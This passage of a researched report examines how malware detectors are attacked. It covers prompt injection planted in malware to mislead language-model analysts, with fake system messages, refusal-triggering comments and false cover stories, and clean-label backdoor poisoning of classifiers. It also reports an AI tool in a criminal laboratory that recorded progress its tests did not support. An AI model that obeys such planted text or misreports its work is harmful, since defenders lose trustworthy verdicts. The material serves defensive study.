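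elShehaby and Matrawy add that a detector may have changed by the time an attack is ready. They trained three types of model on recorded traffic and gave the attacker complete knowledge of each, including the ability to edit features directly. Used the same day, the attacks sharply reduced accuracy. After the models had been retrained overnight on newer traffic, attacks based on the previous day's version left accuracy above 90%.

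The experiment covered only three days, and each day's recordings contain different staged attacks, so the models may have changed more from one day to the next than they would in ordinary use. elShehaby and Matrawy also did not test an attacker with several substitute models. Retraining did little to protect Gmail's file-type model against that kind of attacker.

The main reply to their argument is that an attacker may not need to know anything about the model. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves report that in 2024 Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added small amounts of random padding to an infected machine's packets without access to the detector, and the traffic still worked. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that this is practical, but point out that the effect varied greatly between models. Some changes made no measurable difference, and blind changes can make an attack easier to detect.

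Debicha and colleagues (2023) used substitute models to prepare traffic that would evade the real detector, but assumed that the attacker had half of that detector's training data. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred the detector's reactions from indirect signs such as response times. These signs also vary with network load, and an attacker has to stay on the network for a long time to collect them, and may be noticed.

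Blind changes are the most serious of the three because they take almost no effort. Even a small improvement in the attacker's chances would be worth having if he could tell that it was an improvement, but from outside he usually cannot. An intruder already inside the network gets a little feedback whenever a connection keeps working or suddenly stops, though not enough for the hundreds of trials that attacks on file scanners use.

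In a follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) compared about 2,200 model configurations. Small neural networks with about 30 features resisted attack better than deep ones with 123, even when the deep ones had been trained on altered examples. Fewer than 30% of the strongest attacks tested succeeded against the small network, compared with more than half against the deep ones. But elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the advantage to a component that hides the gradient from the attacker. They also argue that real intruders do not calculate gradients and that blind changes are the most practical attack, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to such changes.

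The available evidence therefore supports only the claim that an outsider would find it hard to deliberately evade a particular company's network detector, and could not be sure of having succeeded. The detector may still miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the tools built into Windows, because this traffic can look much like an administrator's without any disguise.

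## Can malware mislead a language model that analyses it?

Some files get through a pipeline without a clear verdict. A human expert then has to reverse-engineer the program, working out what it does from its machine code. This is slow and expensive, and vendors have begun to give the work to language models. That gives attackers a new opening, because a language model receives its instructions as text, and the malware's author controls some of the text it reads.

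### How a language-model analyst works

Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, describes a prototype that analyses a file in five steps, with no information about the file's origin.

1. Ordinary analysis tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas worth examining.
2. Other tools reconstruct the control flow, a map of the order in which the parts of the program can run.
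3. The language model examines the program function by function. It calls further tools as needed, such as a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, and summarises what each function does.
4. Every finding goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that people can check later.
5. A validator compares the claims in the report with that log, drawing on statements from human experts. The system then calls the file malicious or benign.

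In one test, the model correctly found code that shuts down antivirus programs. It also described another function as a defence against debugging, but the validator marked that claim as unsupported.

Microsoft published results from two tests. Recall is another name for the detection rate.

| | Windows drivers | Files that other systems could not classify |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
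| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The choice of files probably explains the gap between the two tests. The proportion of malicious files does not explain it, because the published rates imply that this was a little over half in both. The first test used drivers, which are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers are known to abuse, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The language models may have seen descriptions of some of them in training. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify and that were waiting for a human expert. All were newer than the models' training data.

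On those harder files, Project Ire would have caught about 580 of some 2,200 malicious programs and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. About half of the files it did not flag would therefore be malware, only slightly less than the share among all the files. A benign verdict from such a system is thus very weak evidence that a file is harmless, though a malicious verdict is useful evidence.

The system can still outdo a person on a particular file. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, a Microsoft research manager said it had several times correctly contradicted a human expert. Microsoft writes on the project's current page, *Project Ire*, that the system "will ship" inside its Defender product.

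Results from 2026 suggest that having a language model structure its analysis or reason more doesn't always improve its verdict. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave six language models the same evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. Each model was tested in two ways, either giving a verdict directly or listing separate claims about the program, which a fixed formula then combined into a verdict. The direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. *sorry i cant help with that*, an August 2026 newsletter from the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports a comparison of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting. More reasoning sometimes led to weaker answers, or to no answer because the model's safety rules blocked it.

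### Why the file's own text is a risk

A language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it, in the hope that the model will take it as an instruction. The text can sit in a comment or an unused part of the file, where it does not affect what the program does.

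Prompt injection works through the meaning of its text, unlike the harmless text that fools classifiers such as MalConv, so attackers can write it without a copy of the model or hundreds of queries. They may want a benign verdict or only want the analysis to stop. A model may stop if its input includes a request that its safety rules forbid or signs that its tools have failed. Attackers can also add so much text that the malicious part no longer fits into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

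Malware that misleads a model is more dangerous if the model can run commands. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) notes that some analysts let a model do this on their computers while it examines malware.

### Attempts in real malware

| Date | Case | Who was behind it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control | Unknown; at least four other actors copied the text | No success reported |
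| June 2025 | Unfinished Windows prototype | Unknown | Failed on both models tested |
| March 2026 | Scripts on Cloudflare's servers | Customers running proxy services | Cloudflare noticed them |
| June 2026 | macOS.Gaslight | Group aligned with North Korea | No test reported |
| September 2026 | GuardBreaker | UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia | No success reported |

All five are attempts, and nobody has shown that the planted text got any of this malware past a defender. A success could go unnoticed, though, because when a model wrongly clears a file, no alert is raised to investigate.

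The prototype of June 2025 was the first case described publicly. Somebody in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal. It looked half-finished because it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Its author's motive is unknown. When Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the planted instruction and continued the analysis.

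Gaslight is a working backdoor that steals browser data and a copy of the file where a Mac stores passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report from SentinelOne's research team, found 38 fake system messages in it. They imitate the format an analysis program uses to pass data to its model, and describe invented faults such as a lack of memory or disk space. They are meant to make the model abandon the analysis or cut it short. SentinelLABS linked the malware to North Korea with high confidence, partly because Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it with a family of rules associated with that country's hackers.

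A month after Gaslight was uploaded to VirusTotal, no static scanner there detected it. This doesn't show that the messages worked, since they target language models rather than ordinary scanners. A sample had 29 detections by the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*.

The security company ESET found the GuardBreaker trick in a script that UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for dangerous weapons information, intended to make a model refuse before it reaches the malicious code. ESET published its findings on 10 September, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

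The two groups that researchers have identified are thus linked to states, not to ransomware. ESET lists several cases of others using the method in software supply chain attacks, which hide malicious code in packages that developers install. One package repeated the same phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counted 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The comment in FRUITSHELL, which falsely describes the script as harmless, appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts. Because the text is identical, defenders can detect it with an ordinary signature. The best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Fetterman's test runs. This is the nearest thing to evidence that methods from real malware can work, but it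 comes from tests rather than real intrusions.

### A cover story works better than a command

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of misleading a model. One adds an explicit command to the malicious program. The other adds a false but coherent account in which the program is part of a security product. Such products record keystrokes, watch other programs and start automatically, so the account gives an innocent reason for the functions that look suspicious. The suspicious evidence remains visible, but the model misinterprets it.

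The main test used 35 Windows programs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious. The cover story changed 30 of those verdicts to benign, while commands changed none. Choi and colleagues then tested the same altered files on two other models and tried an adapted cover story on 40 malicious Linux programs.

| Model | Windows: called benign | Windows: any verdict below malicious | Linux: called benign | Linux: any verdict below malicious |
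|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

The cover story fitted the Linux programs less well, because many resembled malware that hijacks small internet-connected devices, and such malware has little in common with a security product. On Windows, Claude often treated the cover story as suspicious, reasoning that legitimate software rarely contains text justifying its behaviour to analysts.

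A downgrade from malicious to suspicious can still help an attacker, since analysts usually work through the most serious alerts first. But the 71.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro probably overstates the effect. Choi and colleagues counted downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, so a file that GPT had always rated suspicious could count as a downgrade. GPT rated nine files suspicious both before and after the change.

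The zeros are also uncertain, because with only 35 files the true rate of benign verdicts could be as high as about 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. As in much of the research on altered files, nobody ran the altered programs to check that they still worked.

### Large files hide more than false assurances do

After finding the scripts in March, Cloudflare ran a larger experiment, described in its *Threat report* (2026). Its researchers took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, added comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe, and gave the altered scripts to seven models in 18,400 calls.

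Cloudflare reports that detection fell from 67% to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter. File size probably explains most of this. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models detected only 18% of unaltered scripts over 3 MB, compared with 94% or more of those under 500 KB.

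Comparing the same scripts with and without comments shows the effect more clearly. Adding 20 comments lowered the average detection rate across the seven models only slightly, from 68% to 67%. Adding 1,000 raised it to 75%, because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. But the rate for one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments.

An attacker would therefore gain more from burying a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate code library than from adding assurances that the code is safe. The models may have missed some malicious code because Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' input limits, but they also missed malicious code that did fit.

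Neither Cloudflare nor the ALIBI study included harmless files. A model that called everything malicious would have had a perfect score in both.

### Marking the file's contents as data

The obvious safeguard is to keep the model from treating the file's text as instructions. For scripts, Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model sees the code, which doesn't change what the script does. Compiled programs are harder to clean because their text includes server addresses, file names and other evidence the analyst needs.

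Filters that look for planted instructions are only partly effective. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be readable to influence a model. Crawford and McClure tested this on compiled programs in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026). According to Santos-Grueiro's summary of their results in *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), they detected all 20 attacks in lists of a program's strings, but only 15 of 24 injected functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to their learned filter evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. A cover story like ALIBI's would be even harder to filter, because it contains no instruction.

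Another approach is to leave the text in but label it as untrusted. Santos-Grueiro measured the effect with RARE-Bench, a set of harmless Linux programs in matching versions with and without planted text. He gave 20 of these programs to both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 40 cases in total. The models proposed the unsafe action the text called for in 35 cases when the text was mixed in with everything else, and in 15 when the system presented it separately as data. They never proposed the action for the clean versions.

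The remaining 15 proposals did no harm because a conventional program outside the model checked every proposed action against fixed rules. It rejected all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. This protection doesn't depend on the model being hard to mislead, but it covers only the model's actions, not its conclusions.

In a later experiment with 16 other programs and real analysis tools, the planted text reached the same two models in all 32 sessions, but neither proposed the unsafe action. The earlier result of 35 out of 40 is therefore not a general success rate.

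### Checking the evidence behind a claim

Project Ire requires evidence for every claim, which is sensible, but an attacker can manufacture evidence. Suppose a program contains unused text that names a capability, such as stealing passwords. One tool lists the text, a second shows it in decompiled code and a third includes it in a summary. The model then has three apparent confirmations that the program steals passwords, all from the same unused text.

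In Santos-Grueiro's experiment with real tools, a checker that counted such records separately accepted the false claim in all 32 cases, although no tool had produced enough apparent support alone. When the checker grouped records by origin and counted each group once, it accepted none of the 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true comparison claims. In the earlier test with 40 cases, grouping cut accepted false claims from 23 to none.

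Grouping works only if the system records where each piece of evidence came from, and it does not correct other mistakes. With or without grouping, the checker accepted 6 of 32 false claims about programs with no planted text. All the programs were small and artificial, so the results may not carry over to real malware.

Choi and colleagues recommend a similar separation between claims and verified facts. For example, if text in a file names a well-known company as its maker, the system should check the digital signature before the model considers the claim. They did not test such checks, but they did test an instruction telling Gemini to distrust everything in the file and verify any claims. This cut the share of malicious programs it called benign from 82.9% to 42.9%. It is unknown how many harmless programs Gemini would have flagged with this instruction.

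Evidence rules can also reduce accuracy, as the MARS results show. But Choi found that keeping the claims also let him apply a revised scoring rule to old cases without rerunning the models, two of which their provider had withdrawn. A vendor that discovers a new trick could recheck past verdicts the same way.

### Refusals and benign verdicts

GuardBreaker can succeed only if the system stops checking a file after the model refuses to analyse it. ESET advises that missing output should trigger further checks. Garbled answers, which some of Cloudflare's models gave when a script contained 1,000 comments, should do the same. If the pipeline blocks a file only when it receives a correctly formatted verdict that the file is malicious, an attacker can get through by preventing any verdict.

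A model's refusal to analyse a file is a reason for suspicion but not proof that the file is malicious, because models sometimes refuse ordinary security work. Sending every refused file to a person takes time, and Cisco Talos warns in its newsletter that this delay may be all the attacker needs. Talos argues that security teams should control the safety rules of their own analysis models, so that refusals stop fewer legitimate investigations. Another detector, such as a sandbox, could also examine the file first.

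ESET also recommends that no single language model have the authority to declare code safe. As with the two-threshold rule, the danger is in letting one layer clear a file early. If a benign verdict only passes the file to the next check, a successful injection defeats only one layer.

This limits how much work the model can save. In Microsoft's harder test, Project Ire flagged roughly 650 of the nearly 4,000 files. Under ESET's rule, the other 3,300 or so would need another check.

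## Can attackers corrupt what a detector learns?

Poisoning corrupts the data a detector learns from, whereas evasion and prompt injection target a finished detector. It can therefore affect every customer who receives the model. In the laboratory, doctoring a small share of the files is enough to corrupt a detector. Outside the laboratory, unknown attackers have misled the automated systems of several antivirus vendors, but there is no well-documented case of a backdoor in a commercial malware detector.

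### Where the files and labels come from

Vendors have to retrain their models regularly because of concept drift, and each time they need new files labelled malicious or benign. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that satisfactory detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of such files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, because companies write their own programs and popular ones exist in many versions. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label about 80 files a day by hand.

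Vendors therefore depend heavily on three sources, and outsiders can influence all of them:

- Customers' machines send in suspicious files and reports of what they have seen. An attacker can install the product too, and send false reports that change a file's reputation.
- Shared repositories such as VirusTotal accept files from anyone and pass them on to security companies.
- Other vendors' products supply many of the labels. An attacker cannot edit their verdicts, but he can submit files designed to provoke the verdict he wants.

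These verdicts are less independent than they look. According to Reuters, Kaspersky created ten harmless files as an experiment and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. The head of Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test with two slightly modified clean files. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did so a week later. When ten products agree, nine may therefore have copied the other's mistake. Both experiments are old, and security executives told Reuters in 2015 that vendors had become less willing to trust a rival's verdict.

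### Lower accuracy or a hidden backdoor

Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. Its owner would soon notice that it had stopped working.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally except on files that carry a chosen mark, which it lets through. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of poisoning on image classifiers. Wrong labels visibly reduced accuracy. Backdoors succeeded at least 97% of the time and reduced accuracy on unmarked images by at most 3.3 percentage points.

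An invented example shows how a model acquires a backdoor. Suppose an attacker gets 6,000 harmless files with an unusual combination of features into a training set. If only 20 other files have that combination, half of them malicious, the share of marked files that are benign is

(6,000 + 10) / (6,000 + 20) = 99.8%.

The model learns that the mark is strong evidence of harmless software, and the attacker then puts the mark on ransomware. If 60,000 other files also had the mark, half of them malicious, only 36,000 of the 66,000 marked files, or 55%, would be harmless, and the model would learn very little from the mark. A rare mark therefore works better, but it also makes the poisoned files easier to find.

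### How much poison a backdoor needs

Severi and colleagues carried out the first full study of backdoors in malware classifiers. Their attacker controls the contents of some harmless files but not their labels. He doesn't need to change the labels, because antivirus products correctly label the files as harmless. To choose the mark that triggers the backdoor, he uses a method for explaining a model's decisions, which estimates how much each feature pushes a file's score towards malicious or benign.

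The main test used a boosted-tree model and EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files. With 6,000 marked files (1% of the training data) and an eight-feature mark, more than 97% of the marked malware evaded the model. When marked files made up 0.25% of the training data, more than half still did. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

This attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. To make the attack realistic, Severi and colleagues built a tool that marks actual Windows programs, but it could control only 17 features. They also tried to filter out the poisoned files by looking for outliers among the 32 most important features. The table shows the results for the tree model with 1% of the data poisoned.

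| Type of mark | Marked malware that evaded the model | Poisoned files the filter removed | Other harmless files removed | Evasion after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 41% | all 6,000 | 11,184 | 1% |
| Values that say little about either class | 44% | all 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% |
| Combinations already found in harmless files | 17% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

The filter defeated the stronger marks but also discarded about 4% of the harmless training files. It missed almost all the files with the third mark, which was much weaker. When applied to the full list of features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files, so the defender has to guess roughly where the mark is. In other tests with the 17 features, attackers without direct access to the model got 43% to 55% of marked malware past it.

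Severi and colleagues also ran marked programs in a sandbox. The harmless ones all kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still worked as intended. Criminals can discard the broken ones, as they can in evasion attacks.

Later work makes these results less reassuring. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on EMBER's 2018 data and on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, again poisoning 1%. On the newer data, a rare mark placed in randomly chosen harmless files let only 16% of marked malware through. Placing it in harmless files that resembled malware raised this to 99%. The outlier filter still found every file with the rare mark, but it found only 10% of the files with a subtler mark, which also let 99% of marked malware through.

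The results from Utomo and colleagues therefore suggest that a strong backdoor need not be conspicuous, but they edited lists of features and did not build working programs. Antivirus products are also most likely to flag harmless files by mistake when those files resemble malware, and a flagged file might lose the benign label that the attack depends on.

At the same percentage, an attacker would also need more files to poison a larger training set. One percent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but 1% of a vendor's 100 million files would be a million. A criminal could generate that many automatically, but submitting them unnoticed would be much harder. None of these experiments tested whether a smaller share would be enough in a training set of that size.

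### When missed malware becomes training data

An attacker can also poison a model by accident. If altered malware evades the products that supply the labels, it enters the next training set labeled benign. Some systems train on their own predictions, and *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) warns that this leaves them open to poisoning.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* simulated this with the altered Windows malware described earlier. Before poisoning, 26.1% of the altered files evaded a newly trained tree model. That rose to 92.8% when altered files labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data. In effect, the model had learned to treat traces of alteration as a sign that a file was benign. Its F1 score on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so a routine check would not have revealed the poisoning.

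The rise is so large partly because the training data was unusually uniform. The unpoisoned model caught only 28% of the malware in the study's other, more varied collection. A model trained on that collection already missed 72.9% of altered files before any poisoning, so poisoning could not raise its miss rate as much.

The 92.8% figure also depends on every added file having the wrong label. When at most 10% were mislabelled, adding the files generally improved detection of altered malware, because the correctly labelled ones taught the model to recognise it. At 20%, detection got worse on the first collection and better on the second. The danger therefore depends on how often altered malware fools the whole group of products used to label the files. The leading products caught most of the altered files, so a vendor that combines many verdicts faces less risk than one that relies on a single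 classifier.

### Making harmless programs look malicious

Poisoning can also work in the opposite direction, by getting harmless apps flagged as malware. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small pieces of known malware to harmless Android apps, in places where the added code would never run. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 antivirus products. As a check, they rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding anything, and no product flagged any of them.

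The labelling rule determines whether such an app enters a training set as malware. *Maat* (2020) describes a dataset that required only one detection. Thirteen detections would also satisfy the usual Android rules, but not EMBER's much stricter rule for Windows files.

Lan and colleagues then simulated the effect on several models, using about 33,000 training apps. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced a neural network's detection rate from 55% to 43% and that of boosted trees from 85% to 84%. They call this a denial of service, which seems too strong for the trees. With 10% poisoned, the network detected 6% of malware and the trees detected 77%.

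Targeting one harmless app took far fewer files. Five altered copies of TikTok, or 0.015% of the training data, made most of the models flag the real TikTok in every trial when detection thresholds allowed 1% false positives. At a stricter 0.1%, success ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. A vendor could protect well-known apps by checking their digital signatures against a list of trusted developers. Small developers would be easier targets. This attack is more useful for hurting a competitor than for getting ransomware past a detector.

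### The record outside the laboratory

The best-documented case affected Microsoft in 2013. On 6 March, someone began submitting harmless files that contained fragments of antivirus signatures. Microsoft's automated systems mistook the files for disguised malware and generated detections from their harmless parts. The next day, according to Jia and Batchelder (2013), three wrong detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft needed eight hours to correct them. The files Microsoft had quarantined included genuine printer software.

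Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 such files in the first wave and about 2,000 junk files in a second wave that began in late April. All had come through VirusTotal, and many vendors had passed them on and written signatures for them. Two reached the collection that AV-TEST used to test products that August. Other vendors reported similar trouble, and a former AVG executive told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years.

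Nobody has established who was responsible. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had sabotaged rivals this way. Kaspersky firmly denied it, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the Microsoft case. The attack corrupted automatic labelling and signature writing, not a learned model, so it shows that outsiders can get doctored files into the samples vendors learn from, but not that they can plant a backdoor.

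Criminals have tried to poison at least one learned model. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He did not say how much these attempts changed the filter.

A third case is often cited as poisoning but is much weaker evidence. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, records that someone uploaded many mutated versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, adds that several vendors classified the files as that ransomware even though most would not run. It states that the files poisoned the training data but does not measure any harm to a model.

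Few cases are on record, and there are probably others. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and vendors seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have little chance of finding a backdoor.

### What the defences cost

After the 2013 attack, Microsoft began requiring companies that shared samples with it to state where they had found them. These checks help against files that exist only in a repository and that no customer has encountered. They do less against an attacker who publishes harmless marked software and waits for real people to install it. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Criminals can evade such limits with bought or hijacked accounts, though this makes the attack more expensive.

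Waiting before using a label gives antivirus products time to correct their mistakes. *Machine Learning (In) Security* cites a study in which products took about 19 days to detect most threats. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) shows the effect of poor early labels. A detector trained with labels from after the test date appeared to catch 91% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but it caught 72% when trained with only the labels available at the time.

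Delay works best against altered malware that the products miss at first. It does not stop a backdoor made from harmless files, because their benign labels are already correct.

Vendors can also compare a new model with the previous one and release it only if it correctly classifies a trusted set of files. This should catch poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it would miss a backdoor unless the trusted set included marked malware. Running both models on customers' files for a while is more likely to reveal a backdoor, because malware that the old model blocks and the new one passes would stand out. This would work only after the attacker has started using the mark.

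Filtering suspicious files out of the training data can harm a detector more than the poisoning it is meant to stop. Lan and colleagues tested a filter that compares each file's label with those of the most similar files. When no files were poisoned, the filter cut one type of model's detection rate from 67% to 19% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the TikTok attack still worked in at least 90% of trials despite the filter, because the altered copies resembled each other and all had the same wrong label.

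Most of these checks also take time. A vendor that updates its models daily, as Microsoft has described doing, cannot wait 19 days for every label. It can immediately block newly discovered malware by its hash and hold the file back from training until the label settles. Until then, only an older model and the product's other layers can catch new variants of it.

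## Do criminals attack the models or go around them?

Evasion, prompt injection and poisoning all target a model. Criminals who want a ransom don't have to defeat the model if they can get their program to run some other way. They test malware against security products, but there is little evidence that they use the mathematical attacks researchers study. In ransomware intrusions, they often switch off the security software instead, or log in with a stolen password and use tools that no scanner would flag as malicious.

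### Cheap tricks and gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers outside the laboratory beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics and guesswork. The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company that misses an altered file may never find out.

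Their better evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to collect passwords. The detector classifies screenshots and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade the model. The phishers had restyled the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left the name out in 16. None of these changes requires computing the model's gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

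The sample has a serious gap, however, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was benign, so no analyst would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its author made it. The study therefore shows that low-effort tricks are common, but it doesn't rule out more elaborate ones. elShehaby and Matrawy still cited it in 2026 to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

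The attack on Gmail's file-type model showed that gradients can defeat a product in use, but researchers carried it out, not criminals. Nasr and colleagues say a criminal could follow much the same procedure without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. Whether attackers search for changes that work matters more to a defender than whether they calculate gradients.

Two contests suggest how far attackers can get without a model's gradients. In 2020, contestants tried to get 50 malicious Windows programs past a group of learned detectors. The best-defended detector stopped 77% of all the malware submitted, but the winners got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by embedding each one in another program. In 2021, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that the pages got past all seven detectors. The winning pair needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the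 contest's 42 days, while a man working alone needed 608 and finished on day 12. The rules rewarded making few queries, so the winners had reason to wait and be careful, but the comparison still shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reproduce a public argument from 2022 about how much effort evasion takes. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at Sophos, wrote that finding the right changes is easier than building a tool whose output varies enough that defenders cannot recognise it. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, one of the researchers behind GAMMA, replied that his group had never claimed to beat a complete product, only to show that some kinds of model are much less secure than others. Berlin's bet is plausible for campaigns against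 thousands of computers, but it is less reassuring for a company whose attackers need only one file to work for one night.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers study. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions.

### Testing services for criminals

Criminals have for years paid for services that help them get malware past security products by trial and error. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites that sold two such services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Counter-antivirus services check whether security products detect a file, and crypting services alter the file to avoid detection. A customer can alternate between the two until nothing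 flags his malware.

The best known of the four was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest such services in the world. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. Investigators connected the sites to ransomware groups including Ryuk, and the FBI linked one of the crypting sites to at least 37 other investigations. Crypting costs between $15 and $1,000.

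Testing malware on these scanning services is effectively a black-box query attack, and it works the same way whether a learned model or a signature caught the file. VirusTotal would also give a criminal verdicts, but it shares files with security companies. The services' long survival is good evidence that getting past scanners is worth money to criminals. It also suggests that doing so is cheap, although a clean scan doesn't guarantee that the complete product will miss the malware when it runs.

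The owner of the AI-assisted laboratory that Sophos uncovered in 2026 applied the same method to EDR software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that he tested malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, using AI coding tools under human supervision. Help Net Security reports that he took ideas from security companies' research blogs. Arete's *Threat Actors Leverage AI for EDR Evasion* adds that AI agents extracted techniques from such posts, reproduced them and reported the results.

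It is unclear how well this worked. Arete's summary says the tools seemed to evade nearly all the products after a few rounds. But *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* (2026) reports that the laboratory's notes described steady improvement that its test data did not support, apparently because the AI had made it up. The laboratory was also discovered because one of its test machines raised alerts that Sophos could see. Testing against software that reports to its vendor is riskier than using a private scanning service.

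### Switching the software off

An EDR killer spares the affiliate most of this work. ESET's *A deep dive into EDR killers* (2026), published in March, draws on almost 90 such tools that criminals used in real attacks. ESET (2026) put the number at more than 100 in its threat report for the first half of the year.

More than half of these tools for disabling security software rely on a legitimate driver with a security flaw. Drivers run with the same privileges as the core of Windows, so an attacker who exploits the flaw can stop programs that Windows normally protects. Other tools use ordinary administration commands, misuse legitimate clean-up tools, or leave the security software running but cut it off from its servers.

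Affiliates usually choose the killer themselves, while the developers supply the encrypting program. Many affiliates adapt demonstration code that anyone can download. Others buy a finished product, with published prices ranging from hundreds to thousands of dollars. The Gentlemen is an exception because its operators build killers and give them to affiliates. Help Net Security's *GentleKiller targets more than 400 security processes across 48 products* (2026) reports that these operators turned newly published techniques into working tools within days.

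According to ESET, affiliates prefer disabling the security software to disguising the ransomware because developers release new builds often, and making each one undetectable takes time. The encrypting program also has to change many files quickly, which is hard to hide however well the file is disguised. Packing may get the file past the static scanner, but another layer of protection can still catch it in memory or by its behaviour. A killer disables all the layers at once and works with any build. ESET now rarely finds sophisticated disguises in encrypting programs.

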